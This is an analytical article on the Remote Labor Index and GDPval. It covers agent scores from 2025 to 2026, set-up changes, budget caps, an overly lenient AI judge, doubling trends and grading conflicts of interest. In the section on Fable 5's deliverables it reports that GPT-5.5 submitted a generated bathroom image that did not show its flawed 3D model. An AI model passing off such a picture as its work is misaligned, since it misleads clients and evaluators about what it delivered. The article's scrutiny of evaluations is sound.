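Manus is first and Gemini last on every measure, but the order of the others changes. By Elo score, ChatGPT agent moves up from fifth to third, ahead of Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. It completed fewer projects than they did, but evaluators often preferred its work in direct comparisons, most of which were between two failed attempts. By dollars earned, Sonnet 4.5 is second and GPT-5 third, while Grok 4 drops to fourth because the five projects it passed were cheap. Tech Brew's *AI agents still majorly struggle with real-world work* ranked the top three by dollars, so it listed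 Manus, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and did not mention Grok 4.

The gaps in earnings are small, with Sonnet 4.5 earning $100 more than GPT-5, or half the median project price. GPT-5 on the desktop earned the same amount from two projects as Grok 4 did from five, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. Across all entries in the table, evaluators passed 27 deliverables worth about $245 on average, well below the mean project price of $633. The agents succeeded mostly on cheaper projects, so the share of the money they earned was smaller than the share of projects they completed.

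GPT-5 passed two more projects with typed commands than on the desktop, but its two Elo scores differ by only five points, which is nearly an even match. The paper's main table shows the better version, and Scale AI likewise lists each agent's best result, whichever scaffold produced it. Reporting only the best result favours models that get two attempts over those that get one, although here it would not have changed GPT-5's place much.

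Other conditions also varied. Manus and ChatGPT agent ran in their makers' own software. On the advice of early users, Mazeika and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 extra instructions to take screenshots of its output and check its code for errors. Sonnet 4.5 had an advantage if the same instructions would have helped the other models. The table therefore ranks combinations of model, software and instructions.

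The Elo scores give little support to Mazeika and colleagues' conclusion that progress was steady and that newer models generally beat older ones. Manus came first with deliverables it had mostly produced in June 2025. Sonnet 4.5, the newest model, was released in September and came fourth. GPT-5 ranked below ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI had released a month earlier. The index showed clear progress later, but these first agents were too close in age and ability to show much of a trend.

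### From Elo scores to odds

Manus is 491 Elo points behind the human, so the odds against it are 10^(491/400), or about 17 to 1. Its automation rate of 2.5% corresponds to odds of 39 to 1. An Elo score based on that rate alone would be

1,000 − 400 × log₁₀(39) ≈ 364,

which is lower than any score in the table. Even 364 is generous, because the Elo calculation counts a tie as half a win, and some of Manus's six passes may have been ties.

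The other agents' scores are also too high. Gemini's 411 implies a 3.3% chance of beating the human, but Gemini passed only 0.8% of projects. The standard way of fitting Elo scores would not make them all too high, because it matches the human's predicted losses, averaged over all opponents, to the actual ones. Something must have pulled the scores closer together, perhaps a smoothing step or the use of votes from before the audit, but the paper mentions neither. The Elo scores are useful for comparing agents with one another, but the automation rate is a safer measure of how far they were from professional work.

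### What went wrong, and what clients would have accepted

To find out why agents failed, Mazeika and colleagues sorted the evaluators' written justifications from about 400 evaluations.

| Problem | Share of AI deliverables |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

Some of the faults were crude. One agent returned an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes, and others drew childlike pictures out of basic shapes. In some work, a house's appearance changed from one 3D view to the next. Another client wanted a different cut of diamond in an existing ring. Scale AI reported that the agent did not use the supplied image and submitted two newly generated pictures of rings that did not match each other.

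The percentages add up to 113.7%, and each deliverable in the analysis had at least one of these problems, so evaluators recorded more than one problem in at most 13.7% of them. Scale AI nevertheless wrote that a single failed project often had several at once. Evaluators may have stopped at the first fatal flaw, as their instructions allowed, and left other faults unrecorded. If so, the table mostly shows which problem they noticed first, and the less visible ones were more common than its figures indicate.

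In subtler failures, the work missed details in the brief. The Washington Post described a floor plan that looked plausible but did not match the client's hand-drawn sketch, and a web game that worked but lacked the brewing theme the client had requested. A human had made the game for $1,485, and Sonnet 4.5 made its version for less than $30. For the earbud animations, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 built poor 3D models. Manus built none, and its earbuds changed shape between clips.

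Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to the agents' inability to check their own work, especially when that requires looking at a building or playing a game. Graham Neubig, who studies AI agents at Carnegie Mellon University, gave The Washington Post a related explanation. He said a designer would make a 3D model in visual software, but a chatbot usually tries to write code for it because its training concentrates on text and programming.

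Brand and Burnham point out that the first agents had only an hour per project and computers with little of the relevant software installed, and they suspect that the scores understated what the models could do. CAIS and Scale AI later allowed much more time and installed more programs, yet Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model than any in the first ranking, still scored only about 4%. The poor conditions probably caused some of the 2025 agents' failures, but they do not explain most of them.

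Agents succeeded mainly at audio and image projects, and at some report writing, data collection and code for interactive charts. They made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, and joined voiceovers to opening and closing music. Manus passed a project to make two Halloween advertisements for Facebook. These had to combine the client's recipe photographs with a discount code and playful seasonal pictures, and an image generator can do most of that work in one step.

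Scale AI saw a clear pattern of agents doing well when creating something from scratch and badly at complex editing or precise instructions with many steps. The ring and the floor plan fit this pattern, but separating vocals and joining voiceovers to music are both editing jobs on material the client supplied. The length of a job and the need to look at the result may matter more. A short audio job has few files to keep consistent, and an agent can do much of it with standard software commands, while a floor plan requires the agent to read a drawing correctly and then notice its own mistakes. All the agents together passed at most 27 different projects, so either explanation is based on only a few cases.

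## The Remote Labor Index in 2026: from 4% to 41%

For some months after the first ranking, new models hardly raised the top score on the Remote Labor Index. Manus had passed 6 of the 240 projects in October 2025. Manus 1.5 also passed 6, and Manus 1.6 Max passed 7. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed 5 at its default setting and 6 at medium reasoning, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed 3. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 passed 9. Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's office-work agent Claude Cowork, then took the lead with 10, or 4.17%.

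Two much larger jumps followed, in July and November 2026.

| Round | Agent | Automation rate | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July | Gemini 3 Pro | 1.25% | 3 |
| | GPT-5.2 (medium) | 2.5% | 6 |
| | Manus 1.6 Max | 2.92% | 7 |
| | Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| | Opus 4.6 (Claude Cowork) | 4.17% | 10 |
| July | GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| | Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| | Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
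| | Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| | Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published the rates up to July, and Anthropic published the November rates. The project counts are the rates multiplied by 240 and rounded to the nearest whole number.

### A new set-up for July

The July round tested its three models under quite different conditions from those of 2025. The 2025 agents either typed commands through an open-source scaffold called OpenHands or operated a desktop by mouse and keyboard. The coding agents CAIS used in July could do both. For example, an agent could write a script that builds a 3D model, open the result in the modelling program Blender, look at it and correct it there. The desktop also had FreeCAD for technical drawings, Inkscape for vector graphics, Audacity for sound and MuseScore for written music.

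Agents could now work on each project for up to 24 hours, compared with about one hour for the first agents. They could use an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor, for heavy jobs such as rendering, and each model ran at a high level of reasoning. The budget cap rose from $30 to $50, or $150 for Fable 5. Scale AI's leaderboard listed the July scores above a description of the old set-up, including the $30 cap, so readers could easily assume that this cap had applied to Fable 5.

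The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also added a critic, a separate agent that reviews the work before grading, because worker agents tend to overrate their own output. When the worker finishes a deliverable, the critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares them with the brief as a demanding client would. The worker then revises, and this repeats until the critic accepts the work or the run reaches its spending limit. CAIS reports that the loop improves results.

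A critic could catch many of the faults of 2025, such as corrupted files and incomplete work, including videos that stopped after eight seconds, without needing any taste. It also lets the agent spend a larger budget on more rounds of revision. But the critic has only the client's brief to work from, so, like a colleague checking the work, it can't explain what the client wanted beyond what the brief says.

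### How much the set-up contributed

The simplest way to separate the model's effect on scores from the set-up's would be to run an old model under the new conditions. CAIS's account of the July round mentions no such test, and its chart puts scores from the old conditions next to the new ones. The test would have been fairly cheap. Running Opus 4.6 on all 240 projects with a cap of $50 per project would cost at most $12,000 in computation, and grading by three evaluators per project would take about 137 hours in total.

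The published scores still allow a rough estimate of how much the model and the set-up each contributed. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both ran in Claude Code on the same kind of desktop, and Fable 5 passed 18 more projects. Apart from any effect of Fable 5's higher cap, that difference comes from the model. The number of passes rose from 10 with Opus 4.6 to 20 with Opus 4.8, but both the model and the set-up changed. If Opus 4.8 is at least as capable as Opus 4.6, the new set-up at most doubled the score.

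That limit is approximate. With counts this small, repeating either test could easily change the result by several projects. A stronger model may also gain more from the new conditions, because it can use criticism to fix problems that a weaker model could not. In that case, Fable 5 might have scored less than half as much in the 2025 set-up.

CAIS and Scale AI had already given Opus 4.5 much more time and software than the first agents had, and it still passed only 9 projects. So more time and software alone probably did little for the models of that period, and any large effect of the July set-up would have come from the critic, the developers' own scaffolds or the extra money.

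### What the budget caps allowed

A fair comparison of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 also depends on how much text each model's spending cap covered. According to *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8 for the same amount of text. Its cap was three times as high, so it could read and write 50% more. A $100 cap for Fable 5 would have given both models the same allowance. The difference probably had little effect on the ranking, because CAIS chose the caps so that agents would not reach them on too many projects.

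The spending caps are no longer small compared with what a freelancer charges. The median project in the index cost $200, so the old $30 cap was 15% of a typical price, the $50 cap is 25% and Fable 5's $150 cap is 75%. In 2025, the agents spent so little that computing costs were negligible. If prices follow the log-normal curve that the designers describe, about 42% of the projects cost less than $150 when a person did them. On those projects, an agent that spent the full $150 would have cost more than the freelancer, and its work would still count as a success in the automation rate.

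Failed attempts add to the cost of each success. If Fable 5 had reached its cap on every project, the 240 attempts would have cost $36,000, or about $950 for each of the 38 that passed. The same calculation gives $600 for Opus 4.8 and $800 for GPT-5.5. The mean project price was $633. The true costs were lower, perhaps much lower, but these upper limits suggest that in July 2026 a client could not count on saving money by sending every job to the best model.

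### Why Fable 5 has two scores

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) first published Fable 5's rate as 16.1%. The newsletter Import AI (2026) repeated that figure on 6 July, as did The Decoder, and CAIS later changed it to 15.8%.

The likely reason is that the testing was interrupted. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US government, citing national security, ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic switched the model off for everyone, as *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, says that CAIS had run 218 of the 240 projects before the interruption. Unless CAIS had early access, it must have run them within about four days, with dozens of agents working at once.

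新智元 also reports CAIS as saying that the missing 22 projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty, and that Fable 5's rate would be 14.6% even if it failed them all. CAIS gave only percentages, so the counts here are inferred. A rate of 14.6% out of 240 means 35 passes, and 35 out of 218 is 16.1%. The revised 15.8% fits 38 out of 240, so Fable 5 probably passed 3 of the last 22, close to the 3.5 expected at the earlier rate of 16.1%.

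Fable 5 may not have done all of that remaining work itself. When Anthropic restored access on 1 July, it announced that the model would fall back to Opus 4.8 for some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, according to RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026). At launch, some requests already went to Opus 4.8 for safety reasons, but in less than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). With only 22 projects left, the substitution could hardly have changed the result by more than about a percentage point.

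### Better work, and a faked bathroom

CAIS published three of Fable 5's deliverables and judged that a client would not accept any of them as finished work. One was for the client who wanted a new 3D model of an existing engagement ring, with a marquise-cut diamond (a pointed oval) in place of the emerald-cut one (a rectangle with trimmed corners), and realistic pictures in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier agents, but the prongs that hold the stone were crudely rounded. In the tree-care advertisement, the newer models' animation was smoother and followed the voiceover more closely.

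In the apartment project, the client asked for views of a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built a model, but it was misshapen and had no surface textures. GPT-5.5 also used an image generator to produce a good-looking picture of the bathroom, which did not show the model. A client who judged by the picture would not discover its defects until a builder opened the model.

### An AI judge that passed too much

The faked picture is relevant to CAIS's experiment with automated grading. CAIS built an AI judge, an agent that opens the AI's deliverable and the professional's in real applications, inspects both and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. CAIS set the judge's strictness using work by Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Manus 1.6 Max. Human graders had accepted 3.3% of that work, so CAIS adjusted a single threshold until the judge accepted about the same share. It then tested the judge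 on two models whose work had not been used to set the threshold.

| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge passed 43 of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 15, and it passed 45 of Opus 4.8's, while people passed 20. By the human standard, at least 28 of the judge's 43 passes for GPT-5.5 and 25 of its 45 for Opus 4.8 were therefore wrong, and more were wrong if the judge also rejected projects that people passed. The Center for AI Safety tried other reasonable thresholds, but the judge still overstated both models' scores by a factor of about 2.5 to 3.

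The close match on the earlier models is weak evidence that the judge ever worked well, because CAIS chose the threshold to produce that match. A judge that passed a random 3.3% of deliverables would match the human total equally well, while nearly always passing the wrong ones. A better test would compare the judge's verdicts with the human evaluators' verdicts on each project.

CAIS blames the judge's poor command of professional software. A judge that looks at the picture of the bathroom but can't examine the 3D model will miss the deception. The July agents, apparently unlike the earlier ones, also revised their work until another AI, the critic, approved it, which may have made the problem worse. If the critic and the judge overlook similar faults, the revisions would remove the faults the judge could have noticed and leave the rest. This would explain why the errors grew so suddenly,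 but CAIS would have to grade work made without the critic to find out.

The judge did better at ranking. Its order had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the human order, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. It put both new models well above the older ones, and CAIS considers it useful for tracking relative progress. But the new models were easy to separate from the older ones, since people had passed at least 15 projects from each new model and no more than 10 from any older one. The judge found a difference of only two projects between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, while people found a difference of five, so it might well reverse the order of two models that are close together.

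### Longer projects are not harder

By July, agents were passing enough projects for CAIS to try a different measure of progress. Researchers often describe a model's ability at coding by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The method assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, the usual curve is

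ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b ln t,

and the time horizon is the value of t at which p reaches 50%. For this to make sense, b must be clearly above zero.

CAIS grouped the index's projects by how long each had taken a professional and found that the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with length instead of falling. The models still couldn't do some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music by ear or playtesting a real-time game, but they could finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours.

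Suppose Fable 5's score, 15.8%, is its chance of success on a project of median length, 11.5 hours. If b were 0.1, its chance of success would fall only from about 18% on a 3-hour project to 14% on a 45-hour one, and the time horizon would be two thousandths of a second. If b were −0.1, its chance of success would rise with project length and reach 50% at about 24,000 years of work. Fable 5's 38 passes are not enough to distinguish these two slopes, so any time horizon computed from them would be meaningless.

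Length may still matter within a single kind of work. A two-minute animation is probably harder for an agent than a ten-second one. If short music jobs are hard and long coding jobs are easy, pooling them can hide the effect of length, and the freelancers' rough estimates of their hours would obscure it further. Anthropic said when it launched Fable 5 that the model's lead over Anthropic's other models grows with the length and complexity of the task. That is compatible with CAIS's finding, because a lead can grow with length even if success doesn't fall. CAIS kept the automation rate as its main measure.

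### November: Fable 5.2 reaches 41.3%

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the Remote Labor Index scores that Anthropic published with the release. Fable 5.2 passed 41.3% of the projects, while Opus 5.5 managed 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI, 20.8%.

Anthropic probably did not produce these scores alone. CAIS and Scale AI keep 230 of the projects private, and Scale AI runs the manual grading. Hinchcliffe also credits both organisations for the benchmark data in his chart. The scores appear to come from the full index of 240 projects, because they correspond to 99, 51 and 50 projects. Only about a quarter of percentages with one decimal place match a whole number of projects out of 240, so three matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. No whole number of the 230 private projects gives 20.8%.

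It is less certain who ran the agents, which scaffold they used and what spending cap applied, and these details could affect the ranking. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives Fable 5.2's price as $40 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $20 for Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Astra's works out at $50. If July's caps still applied, at $150 for Fable 5.2 and $50 for the others, and we count only output, Fable 5.2 could write 3.75 million tokens per project, Opus 5.5 could write 2.5 million and Astra only 1 million. Astra's deficit of one project against Opus 5.5 would then be weak evidence about which model is better.

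However, spending more does not always improve the score. Franzen reports that on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, Fable 5.2 cost an average of $44.70 per task at its maximum effort and scored lower than at the next setting down. At a still lower setting, it cost $6.72 per task, while Opus 5.5 cost $12.82 for nearly the same score, even though Opus's price per token is half as high. An agent that makes fewer mistakes spends less on correcting them, so Fable 5.2 may not have needed a cap three times as high.

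Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, singles out the Remote Labor Index as a large and important gain, while some other benchmarks barely moved. He concludes that Fable 5.2 can do important tasks that were previously impossible. On AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work, Opus 5.5 had an Elo score of 1,800 to Fable 5.2's 1,785, so graders would prefer Opus 5.5's work about 52% of the time. But on the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 passed 48 more projects than Opus 5.5.

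The kind of work in the index may explain the jump. Many of the projects involve 3D modelling, video and architecture, and Anthropic lists vision among the new model's improvements. An agent that sees better can notice a misplaced wall or a misshapen ring, but better vision is less useful for a written memo. The pass mark could also magnify a moderate improvement. If Opus 5.5 left many projects just short of acceptable, a slightly better model would pass many of them. Mowshowitz's conclusion fits the first explanation better, since projects that were already close to passing were hardly impossible before.

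Two of the newest models appear to have no score yet. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Hong tested on Epoch AI's own tasks, so Astra's 20.8% is an older version's score. Google's strongest model, Gemini 4 Carbon, was still in limited release when Anthropic published its comparison, and Franzen notes that several rows had no score for it. The latest Google result on the index is Gemini 3 Pro's 1.25%, from before the July set-up, so the November ranking is not evidence that Google is far behind.

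### Does the score double every three months?

Hinchcliffe describes the index's top score as having doubled roughly every three months, and warns that the pattern may not continue. The past rate is easy to check. If a score rises from s₀ to s₁ in m months, its doubling time is

m × ln 2 / ln(s₁ / s₀).

The top score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026, a factor of 16.5 in a little over 12 months. That is just over four doublings, or one about every three months. The doubling time was also about three months in both the eight months up to July and the four months after it. CAIS said the frontier had "more than quadrupled" in the first of these periods, which understates the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%, a factor of more than six.

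The starting point is based on only six projects that Manus passed, but a slightly different count would change the doubling time only modestly. It would be 2.7 months if Manus had passed four projects and 3.4 months if it had passed eight.

The change in set-up is a bigger problem. Under the older conditions, the top score rose from 2.5% to 4.17%, less than one doubling. Nearly two more doublings came at once in July, when CAIS introduced the new conditions along with the new models. If the set-up alone accounted for a factor of two, the models' own progress would still be very fast, at about three doublings in the year, or one every four months.

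The rise from July to November looks more like progress in the models, since three product lines made similar gains. Fable's and Opus's scores each rose by a factor of 2.6, and the score of OpenAI's leading model rose by a factor of 3.3. But an improved scaffold or a higher cap could also have raised all three. Rerunning Fable 5 under the same November conditions as Fable 5.2 would settle this.

The top score cannot keep doubling for much longer. One more doubling would bring it to about 83% in February 2027, and another would take it above 100%. A curve based on the odds of passing a project always stays below 100%. Fable 5.2's odds are 99 to 141, or 0.70, while Manus's were 6 to 234, or 0.026, so the odds doubled about every 2.6 months. If they continue to do so, the top score in February would be about 61%, not 83%, although both curves pass through the same scores from October 2025 and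 November 2026. The real limit may be well below 100%, because a second professional would not match the first one's work on every project.

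## How CAIS publishes rankings, and who runs the tests

The Center for AI Safety runs its own leaderboard for the Remote Labor Index. It also runs the AI Dashboard, a website that ranks frontier models on many other tests. According to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, published when the site launched in late 2025, the dashboard has three leaderboards, for text, vision and risk. Each one ranks models by their average score on a set of tests. The dashboard shows remote work separately, as one of three milestones for the AI industry as a whole, and does not include it in any of these averages.

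### What the dashboard measures

At the launch, the text index combined five tests, which covered coding, systems administration, expert reasoning, abstract reasoning and text-based adventure games. The vision index also had five, including navigation, intuitive physics and puzzles. The risk index had six:

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (refusal set) | How useful the model is on biology questions whose answers could also help someone do harm |
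| Agent Red Teaming | How well the model resists jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around its safeguards |
| Humanity's Last Exam (miscalibration) | Overconfidence on difficult academic questions |
| MASK | How easily pressure leads the model to give deliberately false answers |
| Machiavelli | Strategic deception in text-based scenarios |
| TextQuests Harm | Intentionally harmful actions in adventure games |

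Risk scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is safer. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average at the launch, 33.6, so CAIS called it the safest frontier model. That label depends on how the risks are weighted. In a plain average, five points less overconfidence offset five points more help with dangerous virology, which few people would accept.

The milestones are artificial general intelligence (AGI), the automation of remote labour, and self-driving cars. CAIS measures AGI by its own definition and remote labour by the Remote Labor Index. It measures self-driving by how often drivers take over from Tesla's software, using records from a community project.

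A model's rank in the text or vision index can differ from its rank on remote work. Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked first in both indexes at launch, and Opus 4.5 ranked second. On the Remote Labor Index, however, Opus 4.5 passed 9 projects and Gemini 3 Pro passed 3. A gap of six projects is not large, but Gemini clearly did not keep its lead. A visual puzzle is a short exercise with a definite answer, whereas a floor plan requires an agent to work for hours in unfamiliar software and keep dozens of files consistent.

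Broader indexes have the same limitation. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 169 on it in October. The two models are also almost level on the Remote Labor Index, with 51 and 50 projects. Fable 5.2 scored about 174 on the Epoch index, and Hinchcliffe notes that its uncertainty range overlaps Astra's, but it passed nearly twice as many projects as Astra on the Remote Labor Index. The Epoch index put the three models in a similar order but did not show how large Fable 5.2's lead would be.

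### How dropping a test can reorder models

The order in an averaged index also depends on which tests are in it. Here are two invented models with scores on five tests like those in the text index:

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 70 | 55 |
| Systems administration | 55 | 50 |
| Expert reasoning | 40 | 46 |
| Abstract reasoning | 50 | 48 |
| Adventure games | 40 | 46 |
| Average of all five | 51 | 49 |
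| Average without coding | 46.25 | 47.5 |

Model A leads by two points until the evaluator drops the coding test, and then B leads by 1.25. Neither model has changed. In general, if A leads by d points on the average of n tests, and by g points on the test that the evaluator removes, the new lead is

(nd − g) / (n − 1).

The order flips when g is greater than nd, which is 10 points in this example. Adding a sixth test would also put B in first place if B beat A on it by more than 10 points.

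An evaluator may reasonably drop a test, for instance because all the leading models now score close to 100% on it, but the old and new averages are then no longer comparable. In the example, A's average falls by almost five points, which someone who checks the index only twice a year could mistake for a decline in performance. Tests with a wide spread of scores also affect the order more than tests where all models score about the same, even though each test has the same weight in the average.

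The Remote Labor Index avoids these problems because its headline score is a share of one fixed set of projects. Its weakness is that CAIS and Scale AI have changed the set-up between rounds. CAIS promised "apples-to-apples comparisons" on the dashboard's three leaderboards, where it runs the same tests on every model itself. The remote-labour milestone does not meet that standard because it compares agents from 2025 with agents that had far more time, money and software.

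### Who does what

CAIS and Scale AI divide the work on the Remote Labor Index. In 2026, CAIS said it ran the agents itself, while Scale organised the human grading. The Decoder reported that evaluators at CAIS score the work, but CAIS credits its partners at Scale with all the manual evaluations. CAIS directs anyone who wants a model evaluated to a contact at Scale, which may also be selling training data to the developers that apply.

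CAIS does not state who paid for the July round. The cost was probably modest. The budget caps for the three models add up to at most $60,000, and grading them with three evaluators per project would take about 410 hours at the 2025 pace. Even at $50 an hour for grading, the total would be little more than $80,000, plus graphics processors and staff time. Either organisation could afford that. Who paid matters more than the amount, because a developer that pays for its own evaluation is a customer of the evaluator.

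### Which models get tested, and how soon

CAIS has said it will keep adding "major model releases" but has not defined the term. Scale AI's leaderboard had 15 entries in July 2026: five each from Anthropic and OpenAI, three versions of Manus, and two Google models. It had no open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It also lacked GPT-5.4, released in March, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February, which are both major releases by most standards, so a model's absence from the list is not evidence that it did badly.

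The choice of scaffold, the agent software a model runs in, may favour some developers. CAIS prefers to use the strongest scaffold available for each model family, but in July it described doing this only for Anthropic and OpenAI models. Google has its own coding agent, Antigravity, which CAIS mentioned in the newsletter that launched the dashboard. A Gemini model could presumably run in Antigravity, but CAIS has not announced such a test.

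CAIS publishes new scores at irregular intervals. Opus 4.6's score of 4.17% was public by 13 February, when Brand and Burnham cited it as 4%, and CAIS did not report a higher score until about the start of July. GPT-5.5's result came more than two months after the model's release in April. Fable 5's came less than four weeks after release, even though US government restrictions were in force for most of that time. Scale AI lists slow and expensive grading as a limitation that makes frequent testing difficult.

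Fable 5.2 had no wait, since Anthropic included its score in the comparisons published with the model. Grading one agent takes about 91 hours of work even with two evaluators per project, so the graders must have had Fable 5.2's deliverables before the launch. Early access helps readers by giving them a result while they are deciding whether to buy. But it also lets a developer see its score in advance and leave a disappointing one out of its announcement. CAIS and Scale AI could prevent this by committing to publish every evaluation developers request, but neither mentions such a rule in its description of the index.

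### Changes without a log

CAIS revised Fable 5's rate from 16.1% to 15.8% on its website without adding a note. Its *AISN #76*, a later issue of the same newsletter, gives 16.1%. The Decoder's article includes a caveat about the interrupted test, but CAIS's post no longer does. Readers who find both figures have to rely on other people's reports to work out why they differ. The change is only 0.3 points, and CAIS was right to complete the test, but a dated line at the foot of the post would have been enough to explain the revision.

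Scale AI also edits its leaderboard in place. The October 2025 version showed "±0.00" after every automation rate, directly above a note that the measure has no confidence interval. Readers could easily have taken the zeros to mean that the scores were exact. By July 2026, Scale AI had removed the zeros and the date of the last update, and had added a phrase to clarify that Manus's 2.5% was the top score at launch. But it kept the heading "Absolute Automation is Near Zero" on the same page as Fable 5's 15.8%.

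The two organisations' lists also differ slightly. CAIS's July chart includes xAI's Grok 4 at 2.08%, but Scale AI's leaderboard omits it. The model was apparently missing from the start, since Scale AI's October 2025 version has only five scores, while Mazeika and colleagues had ranked six agents. The omission may be an oversight, but outsiders cannot tell without a record of changes.

### What each organisation stands to gain

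Scale AI earns money from the companies whose models it grades, as does Mercor, which created APEX-Agents. Scale AI could please a customer by grading its model generously, or more subtly, by selling it training data suited to the test. Scale AI's graders see how every model fails on the private projects, so the company knows what kind of data would raise a customer's score. It could sell that data without leaking any of the projects, and the customer's model would move up the ranking.

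Meta, which develops its own AI models, holds a large stake in Scale AI, so Scale has a reason to favour Meta or mark down its rivals. The July leaderboard shows no obvious sign of bias. It includes no Meta model, and two of Meta's competitors, Anthropic and OpenAI, hold the top three places. This is only weak evidence against bias, because harsh grading would lower all the rivals' scores without changing their order.

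CAIS has a different kind of interest, because fast progress in automation makes its warnings seem more urgent. Part of its mission, according to its *Terms of Service*, is to promote safety standards. It also raises money from the public, and the newsletter that introduced the dashboard opened with an appeal for donations. CAIS also chose the larger budgets and the critic loop, which helped raise scores in July.

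CAIS's conduct so far does not suggest that it inflates results. The first top score it published was 2.5%, which suited people who thought AI was overhyped. In July, it published the human scores instead of its AI judge's much higher ones, and explained why the judge was wrong. It also told readers that none of the Fable 5 deliverables it showed was good enough for a client.

The division of labour also makes it harder for CAIS to exaggerate progress, because Scale AI's graders would have to go along with it, and Scale AI has no obvious reason to want that. Scale AI uses the labels AD-1 and AD-2 in its instructions for comparing two AI deliverables, which suggests that graders don't see the models' names. It doesn't state this outright, and it would be worth confirming, because hiding the names is the simplest protection against favouring a customer.

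### What outsiders can check

CAIS and Scale AI have published their method, ten complete projects and the code for the platform on which graders view the work. Anyone can run an agent on the ten public projects and grade the results. This helps in understanding the test, but ten projects are too few to check a score reliably. If an agent's true pass rate is 41.3% and the public projects are typical, it will pass between one and seven of them about 98% of the time. An agent with a true rate of 15.8% would pass none of them about 18% of the time.

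The other 230 projects are private, which protects the ranking against models that have learned the answers. But this also makes biased or careless grading harder to detect, because outsiders cannot compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether they agree with the grade.

Some of the missing details have nothing to do with secrecy. In February, Brand and Burnham could not find out how many evaluators had graded each project in tests run after the original paper. They learned that newer agents had more time and software only because the CAIS and Scale AI team told them. CAIS has since improved on this by describing the July set-up in detail, but it did not give the number of evaluators.

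Epoch AI, which employs Burnham, also reviews benchmarks and grades them Verified or Flawed, or marks them "Not enough info" if it cannot reach a verdict. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported four new reviews, one Verified and three Flawed, and said that four other benchmarks lacked enough information. Epoch AI marks the Remote Labor Index "Not enough info" without saying why. The private projects are a likely reason. The mark means that Epoch AI republishes the scores without having vouched for the test, not that it found the index unsound. Its description of the index is also out of date, as it still puts current scores in the low single digits.

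CAIS and Scale AI could let an outside auditor see the private work under a confidentiality agreement. At the graders' soft limit of 20 minutes per project, one person could recheck all 99 of Fable 5.2's passes in 33 hours. Checking a random sample of 100 failures would take about as long and would show whether graders had been too strict.

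## GDPval and its independent re-run

GDPval is a benchmark of professional work that OpenAI announced in September 2025. Anyone can download a sixth of its tasks, whereas most of the Remote Labor Index is private. OpenAI uses human experts to grade the work. Artificial Analysis runs its own version on the public tasks, with AI judges.

### From the US economy to 1,320 tasks

*GDPval*, named after gross domestic product, draws its occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and together make up about three quarters of it. In each sector, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. They had GPT-4o classify every task that O*NET lists for an occupation as digital or not, and an occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, after weighting for relevance, importance and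 frequency. The final list has 44 occupations, because retail has only four, and together they earn about $3 trillion a year.

Some of GDPval's 44 occupations are surprising, such as registered nurses, police supervisors and concierges. The test covers only the work they do on a computer, such as writing a nurse's care plan. Each occupation has 30 tasks, five of them public. General and operations managers earn a total of $477 billion a year and concierges earn $1.8 billion, yet both occupations count equally. An occupation's total earnings help it get into the test but don't affect its weight in the score, so the score doesn't estimate how much of the economy AI could handle.

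Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, and OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. Each task has a request, often reference files, and a deliverable made by a professional. According to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), some deliverables are real work products and others resemble them. At least three people reviewed every task, partly to make sure someone else in the occupation could complete it with the information supplied.

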